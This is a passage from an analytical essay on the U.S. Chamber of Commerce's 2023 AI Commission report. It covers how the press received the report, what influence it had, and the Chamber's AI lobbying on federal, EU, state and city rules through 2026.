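Journalists were mainly surprised that a business lobby wanted regulation. The Inquirer's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls for AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters story, described this as "a departure from the business lobbying group's typical anti-regulatory stance" and noted that the rules might have broad exceptions. The Hill's *US Chamber commission says AI regulation should be ‘top priority’ for Congress* presented the report as a sign that large companies wanted a key role in writing the rules, and called it "short on specifics."

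Reuters attributed the call for regulation to the Chamber, not the Commission. This was good publicity for the Chamber, which looked open to regulation without committing to every recommendation. The Chamber also encouraged others to spread the news by offering sample social media posts and a hashtag.

The harshest review was Gizmodo's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce Says Congress Should Really Do Something About This*, which predicted "limp regulation" that would not help the people most affected by AI. It also complained that the report did not explain what AI is or give details of the proposed rules. The first complaint was unfair, because the commissioners had written a chapter on defining AI. The second was partly right, because they wrote more than twenty pages on regulation but left most of the duties for high-risk systems to Congress.

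Gizmodo had a stronger case about artists, many of whom were angry that companies had trained image generators on their work without permission. The commissioners' recommendations on intellectual property cover only patents, so they do not address this dispute. Elsewhere, the commissioners supported wider access to large collections of text, partly so that outsiders could check the data for problems with privacy, bias and intellectual property. That might help artists or writers discover that a company had used their work, but it would not give them a right to refuse or to be paid.

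Much of the praise and publicity came from people with ties to the Commission. In the R Street article, Thierer called the report and NIST's framework together a "constructive, consensus-driven framework" and a "uniquely American approach." Two days later, in the Technology Liberation Front's *US Chamber AI Commission Launches* (2023), he recommended the report again. Both times, he disclosed that he had been a commissioner.

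The law firm BakerHostetler was less open about its connections. In a neutral summary on the legal news site JD Supra, it disclosed that the Commission had cited two articles by the firm's lawyers. The Commission had used one to support a warning against one-size-fits-all transparency rules. But the firm did not mention that Ferguson, the Commission's co-chair, had led its lobbying team until 2022. The trade group CDIA, which represents credit bureaus and background-check companies, also posted a summary of the five pillars.

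Published criticism of the report from unions, civil rights groups, consumer groups or AI safety organizations is hard to find. This doesn't show that they agreed with it, since they may have had more urgent things to respond to. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the original ChatGPT, five days after the report came out. Public Citizen's *Joint Letter to Sen. Schumer and Sen. Rounds on AI Guardrails* shows what some of these groups wanted. The signers included the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main federation of American unions, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. They asked senators for a package of AI laws that would protect workers and civil rights and address elections and misinformation. The Commission had relied much more on voluntary standards.

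### The contrast with the White House Blueprint

In its press release, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce contrasted the report with the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It repeated its complaints that the Blueprint's recommendations would make the country less competitive and that its definitions were broad enough to bring "basic computing systems" under regulation.

The commissioners expected the nonbinding Blueprint to have little effect on companies. They also observed, correctly, that it defined automated systems very broadly. However, the White House had limited the Blueprint's principles to systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services, and had excluded basic infrastructure such as web hosting, data storage and networking. The Chamber could reasonably worry that agencies would later turn the principles into binding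 rules, but it exaggerated how much computing they covered.

The press release was also misleading about how much the two documents differed. The commissioners had taken much of their advice on notice and explanation directly from the Blueprint, and both documents called for protection against discrimination by algorithms. They differed more on what should happen after someone receives a notice, where the White House went further. It wanted people to be able to opt out of an automated system where appropriate and to reach a person who could fix mistakes.

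### Influence on government

The Chamber sent the report to Congress twice in 2023. Quaadman (2023) submitted it to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 15 for a hearing on rules for AI. In December, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent it to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, along with nine requests of its own. Both letters came from the report's sponsor, so they are not evidence that any legislator used it. A bill or agency paper crediting the Commission would be better evidence, but there is no well-known example.

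The commissioners may have had more influence in person than through the report. Christina Montgomery of IBM, a former commissioner, testified at the Senate hearing alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI. Like the Commission, she asked Congress to regulate AI according to the risk of each use. But IBM had been promoting the same idea since 2020, so she would probably have said this anyway.

Later policies are difficult to trace to the report because many of its ideas were already popular. The commissioners wrote that a consensus on risk-based regulation was emerging in the United States, Britain, Canada and the EU. On immigration, President Biden told agencies in October 2023 to make it easier for AI experts to enter the country, but the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended attracting such experts two years earlier. President Trump made such immigration harder in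 September 2025 by imposing a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B petitions.

The National Security Commission had a much clearer route to influence. Congress created it by law in 2018 to provide advice, and put some of its recommendations into the annual defense acts for 2021 and 2022. Members of Congress and two cabinet secretaries chose its 15 members. Corporate interests were still represented, as Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it and executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were members. The Chamber's commissioners overstated that commission's success in one case, writing that it had "established" an academy to train digital specialists for the government when it had only proposed one.

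In February 2024, the leaders of both parties in the House created an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. Unlike the members of either commission, the task force's members could introduce and vote on bills. They published their report that December, less than three weeks before the end of that Congress, which left almost no time to pass anything. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), Crenshaw said the findings "closely align" with the Chamber's call for risk-based rules tailored to each sector. The Chamber had wanted risk-based rules since before it set up the Commission, so the agreement is weak evidence of the Commission's influence.

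## The Chamber's AI lobbying after the report, 2023–2026

After March 2023, the Chamber continued to lobby on AI in its own name and often cited the Commission's report in support. Most of what it did in the states fits the reading that it used "risk-based" mainly as a reason to oppose binding rules, including duties like those the Commission had endorsed. A more generous reading is that it kept to the Commission's line by asking for national, narrow and risk-based rules, and it did support a few binding rules.

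The Chamber's federal disclosures don't show how much it spent lobbying on AI, because they give one total per quarter for all issues, including taxes and trade.

### Biden's executive order and the EU AI Act

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, gave federal agencies a long list of tasks and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Washington Times (2023) reported that big technology companies and free-market advocates were attacking the order as a threat to innovation. The Chamber's response was milder. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI EO Timeline* (2023), Quaadman called the order "a step towards" the risk-based framework that the Chamber wanted. He liked its plans to attract skilled workers, coordinate agencies and speed up technical standards, which largely matched the Commission's advice.

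Quaadman complained that short, overlapping deadlines would leave too little time for comment. He also warned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau not to treat the order as "a license to do as they please." He did not object to the order's main binding duty on AI companies, which was to share test results. The Chamber would probably have complained about this duty if it opposed every binding rule, though his silence doesn't show that the Chamber supported it.

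President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Chamber sent its proposals to the new administration that March. Richards later wrote that many of the proposals' core principles appeared in Trump's AI Action Plan. Richards also asked for a "learning period" in which Congress could write a national law without competing state laws.

The Chamber was much more hostile to the EU AI Act. When European lawmakers agreed on the final terms in December 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wrote that the law failed to balance risk and innovation and might allow discrimination against American firms. The EU adopted the law in 2024. In June 2025, Poland proposed to "stop the clock" on the parts that had not yet taken effect, and the Chamber strongly supported the delay.

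Helzer and Torres (2025), two Chamber officials, argued that the EU was asking companies to follow rules it had not finished. National supervisors were not ready, guidance for particular industries was still in draft, and a code of practice for general-purpose models was late. The Chamber's AI Commission had made a similar argument against mandatory audits. But Helzer and Torres also objected to the law's substance, including its documentation duties and definition of high risk.

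Their statistics were less convincing. They compared the 13.5% of EU enterprises that used AI in 2024 with the 98% of American small businesses that used at least one "AI-enabled tool," a far looser measure. The US Census Bureau, which asks businesses whether they use AI to produce goods or services, found that only about 9% did in mid-2025.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, which had been due to apply from August 2026. Euronews (2025) quoted Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird, who expected some resistance because the Commission had skipped the usual impact assessments and consultations.

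### The veto requests in Colorado and California

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed Senate Bill 205 on May 17, 2024. *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed*, from the software trade group SIIA, described it as the first broad American law on private companies' development and use of AI. The law resembled the Commission's plan in several ways. Most of its duties concerned high-risk systems, and it set separate duties for developers and deployers and required impact assessments and notice to the people affected. Companies that followed the NIST AI Risk Management Framework could use that in their defense, and the law did not require outside audits. It went further than the Commission by letting people appeal a decision.

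The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had asked Polis for a veto ten days earlier. It complained that legislators had rushed the bill without first checking for gaps in existing law, and cited the Commission's report as the model for how to proceed. The citation was fair, since the Commission did want governments to look for gaps first. But the Chamber did not mention how much of the bill the Commission had recommended, or name any duty it wanted Colorado to change. It also warned that the bill could stop small businesses from using AI, although the law as enacted excused many companies with fewer than 50 employees from the impact assessments.

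Polis signed the law with misgivings. Richards thought his signing statement "sounded more like a veto," and by June Polis and other state leaders had promised to revise it, according to Colorado Politics (2024).

California's SB 1047 covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. Developers could also have been liable for catastrophic harm. In August 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. The Chamber argued that developers of open-source models, which anyone can modify, might find the requirements impossible to meet, and that small businesses would then lose access to these models. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), a separate organization, led another letter against the bill.

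Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected partly that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, a view close to the Commission's. The Chamber had also called the bill premature and said it would "duplicate the federal efforts." Biden's order was the main federal effort that bound developers, and Trump revoked it five months after the Chamber's letter.

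### The campaign to stop state AI laws

The Chamber had opposed a patchwork of state AI laws since at least November 2023, when it and more than 60 state and local chambers wrote to state leaders. It wanted states to promote the use of AI and leave regulating it to the federal government. The Commission had also warned of a patchwork, but never recommended that federal law preempt state laws.

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) organized five other national trade associations and many state and local chambers to support it. They told Senate leaders that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 state and local AI bills that year, and that small businesses could not afford to keep track of different rules. They also wrote that 25% of small business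 owners were not using AI tools because of legal worries. Three days earlier, Helzer and Torres had reported that 98% were using at least one AI tool. Both figures can be right only if many of the 25% were avoiding some AI tools while using others.

Richards disputed the objection that the moratorium would leave people unprotected, saying that states could still enforce their general consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws against companies using AI. This was consistent with the Commission's principle of applying existing law first. Neil Bradley, the Chamber's chief policy officer, rejected the word "ban" and called the moratorium a "time-limited approach" that would give Congress breathing room.

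But the Commission had wanted legislators to fill the gaps in existing law. The moratorium would have stopped states from filling them for a decade, without requiring Congress to do anything. The coalition asked only for time for Congress to adopt rules "as necessary," but proposed none. The Commission had also preferred soft law partly because AI changes too quickly for statutes, which makes ten years a long time to wait for a national rule. Together, these facts are strong evidence for the harsher reading.

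The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the moratorium. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) commended him the same day and asked Congress to make a national policy permanent. When the White House proposed an outline for one in March 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also applauded it.

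ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order. The task force had its first success in Colorado, whose 2024 law had not yet taken effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). The state's attorney general agreed that day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days later. Colorado's legislators then replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189.

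### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have preempted for three years state laws on the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Samp, Tobey and colleagues noted in *US Federal* that the draft also required third-party audits and protected whistleblowers.

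Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake" because states could no longer respond to new harms from a fast-moving technology.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a later version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the original bill would have barred states from imposing their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that allows stricter state laws. Its full text was still unpublished on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will very likely have to reintroduce the bill in a House with a Democratic majority.

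The FRONTIER Act would be a good test of the Chamber's motives, because the original version offered companies uniform national rules in return for binding duties and compulsory audits. However, a public Chamber position on the bill is hard to find. The Chamber's July publications include comments on Colorado's AI laws, but no title from July or August mentions the FRONTIER Act.

In November, the Chamber published *AI & Antitrust* (2026) on another federal question. Some AI companies wanted to cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, and the paper reported what antitrust experts thought. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The experts' opinions do not commit the Chamber to the same position.

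### New York City's bills

The New York City Council held a hearing on ten AI bills on October 5, 2026. Tomkowitz (2026), a senior director at C_TEC, objected to most of them on the Chamber's behalf but did not oppose the whole package.

Tomkowitz's objection to Introduction 2602 was the closest to the Commission's advice. The bill would require third-party validation before a company could market, sell or deploy an AI system. Tomkowitz argued this could amount to government approval and would burden low-risk products. He asked the council to limit the bill to clearly defined high-risk uses and to replace mandatory approval with risk assessments and documentation. The Commission had also preferred assessments to compulsory outside checks, but only until there were agreed standards. Tomkowitz did not say the Chamber would accept mandatory validation once such standards existed.

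He argued that two other bills, on chatbots and disclosure, would apply to ordinary customer service software. He also opposed letting individuals sue AI companies and paying bounties to whistleblowers, saying both could encourage speculative lawsuits. He wanted the city to write its standards before enforcing them, which is reasonable because companies can't comply with standards that don't exist yet.

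Tomkowitz supported emergency planning and legal protection for workers who report safety concerns in good faith. He also backed efforts to deal with harmful deepfakes and to make AI incidents more transparent, provided companies had enough time to check the facts before reporting one.

He suggested that the city might not need its own bills because New York State had recently enacted the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced models. But Bradley had earlier cited New York, along with Colorado and California, as an example of rushed state action that risked stifling innovation. The Chamber was therefore using a state law to argue against city bills while asking Congress to override the states.

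### Colorado's draft rules

SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. After an adverse decision, companies must tell the person about the system's role, and in some cases the person can ask for a human review. The attorney general must write detailed rules before the law takes effect. The Chamber commented in July and September, and again for a hearing on October 26.

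The main dispute was over when a system "materially influences" a decision. Suppose software gives a job applicant a low score, and a recruiter then reads the résumé and rejects the applicant. The October draft presumes that the score influenced the decision because the decision matched the score. The employer can rebut this by showing, for example, that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw (2026) argued that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation" and penalizes a tool for being accurate.

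Crenshaw was right that agreement doesn't prove influence. But the employer, not the applicant, has the records of how the decision was made, so it makes sense to ask the employer for the evidence. The Chamber's earlier proposal, made in July in *Colorado ADMT Comments* (Crenshaw, 2026), would have made enforcement much harder. The test would have been whether the reviewer had the practical ability to override the software, "not whether they routinely do so." A regulator would have had difficulty proving a case against an employer whose recruiters never disagreed with the software.

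The Chamber also wanted the rules to exclude software that applies fixed criteria set by people, such as an automatic cut-off. This would fit C_TEC's earlier preference for defining AI as systems that learn, which the Commission had adopted, but it fits badly with the Commission's principle of neutrality between techniques.

Several of the Chamber's other requests would weaken protections that the Commission had recommended in some form. The table combines the August and October drafts.

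| What a draft would require | What the Chamber wanted | What the Commission had advised |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the principal reasons for an adverse decision | A plain-language description first, with more detail on request | Tell people why a system produced its result |
| Name each source of the personal data used | Name only the types of source, such as public records | Give people information about the data collected on them |
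| Disclose a person's final score or ranking on request | Disclose only the categories of data behind it | Nothing specific on scores |
| Use an independent human reviewer, without help from automated decision tools | Allow any trained reviewer with the power to override, and allow such tools | No procedure for review or appeal |

The request about explanations conflicts most clearly with the Commission's advice. In September, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that the draft amounted to an "explainability mandate" because a company could not comply unless it could explain the main reasons for a decision. He wrote that this would effectively prohibit systems that nobody can explain. But a company using such a system could not follow the Commission's advice either.

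Some of the Chamber's practical complaints were stronger. The first draft barred reviewers from using any automated decision tools, which could make reviews slow and expensive for an insurer with thousands of cases. The draft also implied that a review was meaningful when it reversed the original decision, and Crenshaw reasonably asked the state to clarify that a careful reviewer may agree with the software.

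The attorney general had promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations," but Crenshaw wanted something binding, such as a delay of at least 12 months after the final rules. He also wanted the state to publish an estimate of the cost to businesses, to presume that companies following NIST's framework or similar laws elsewhere were complying, and to accept the notices that lenders already send under federal credit law. The Commission would probably have agreed with the last two ideas, given its preference for soft law and existing law.

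The Chamber got part of what it wanted in the October draft. The draft adopted the narrower of two proposed standards for "materially influence," as the Chamber had asked, and confirmed that people's right to correct their data does not cover scores or predictions.

The same rules cover HB 26-1263, Colorado's new law on chatbots. The first draft required a chatbot's operator to remind users every three hours that they were talking to an AI, or to keep a notice on the screen. The Chamber asked for more flexibility and for less demanding annual reports from smaller operators. It also asked for clear criteria for identifying services that encourage emotional dependence in children, so that operators could still offer role-play and emotional support. It did not ask the state to abandon the rules. The Commission's advice is little help on these questions because the Commission held all its hearings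 before ChatGPT came out.

The Chamber's general attitude to state rules had hardened by 2026. In its 2024 letter asking Polis for a veto, it wrote that guardrails "are important when gaps exist." In May 2026, asking him to veto a bill on prices and wages set by algorithm, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wrote that guardrails "can be appropriate when genuine regulatory gaps exist" and the law targets demonstrable harms.

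### Binding rules that the Chamber supported

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Richards praised it as proof that Congress could pass "crucial legislation." The act addressed a gap the Commission had used as an example, so here the Chamber and the Commission agreed on a binding rule. However, Richards was writing after the bill had passed and was using it to argue for the moratorium.

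The Chamber's support for the SECURE Data Act is better evidence against the harsher reading, because the bill was still before Congress. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on AI Markup* (2026), Crenshaw recommended it to senators as a national privacy law that would let people delete and correct their data and give them protections related to "certain automated decision-making." The law would bind companies, but the Chamber wanted a single national standard instead of a patchwork of laws, with enforcement by the FTC and state attorneys general and no private lawsuits.
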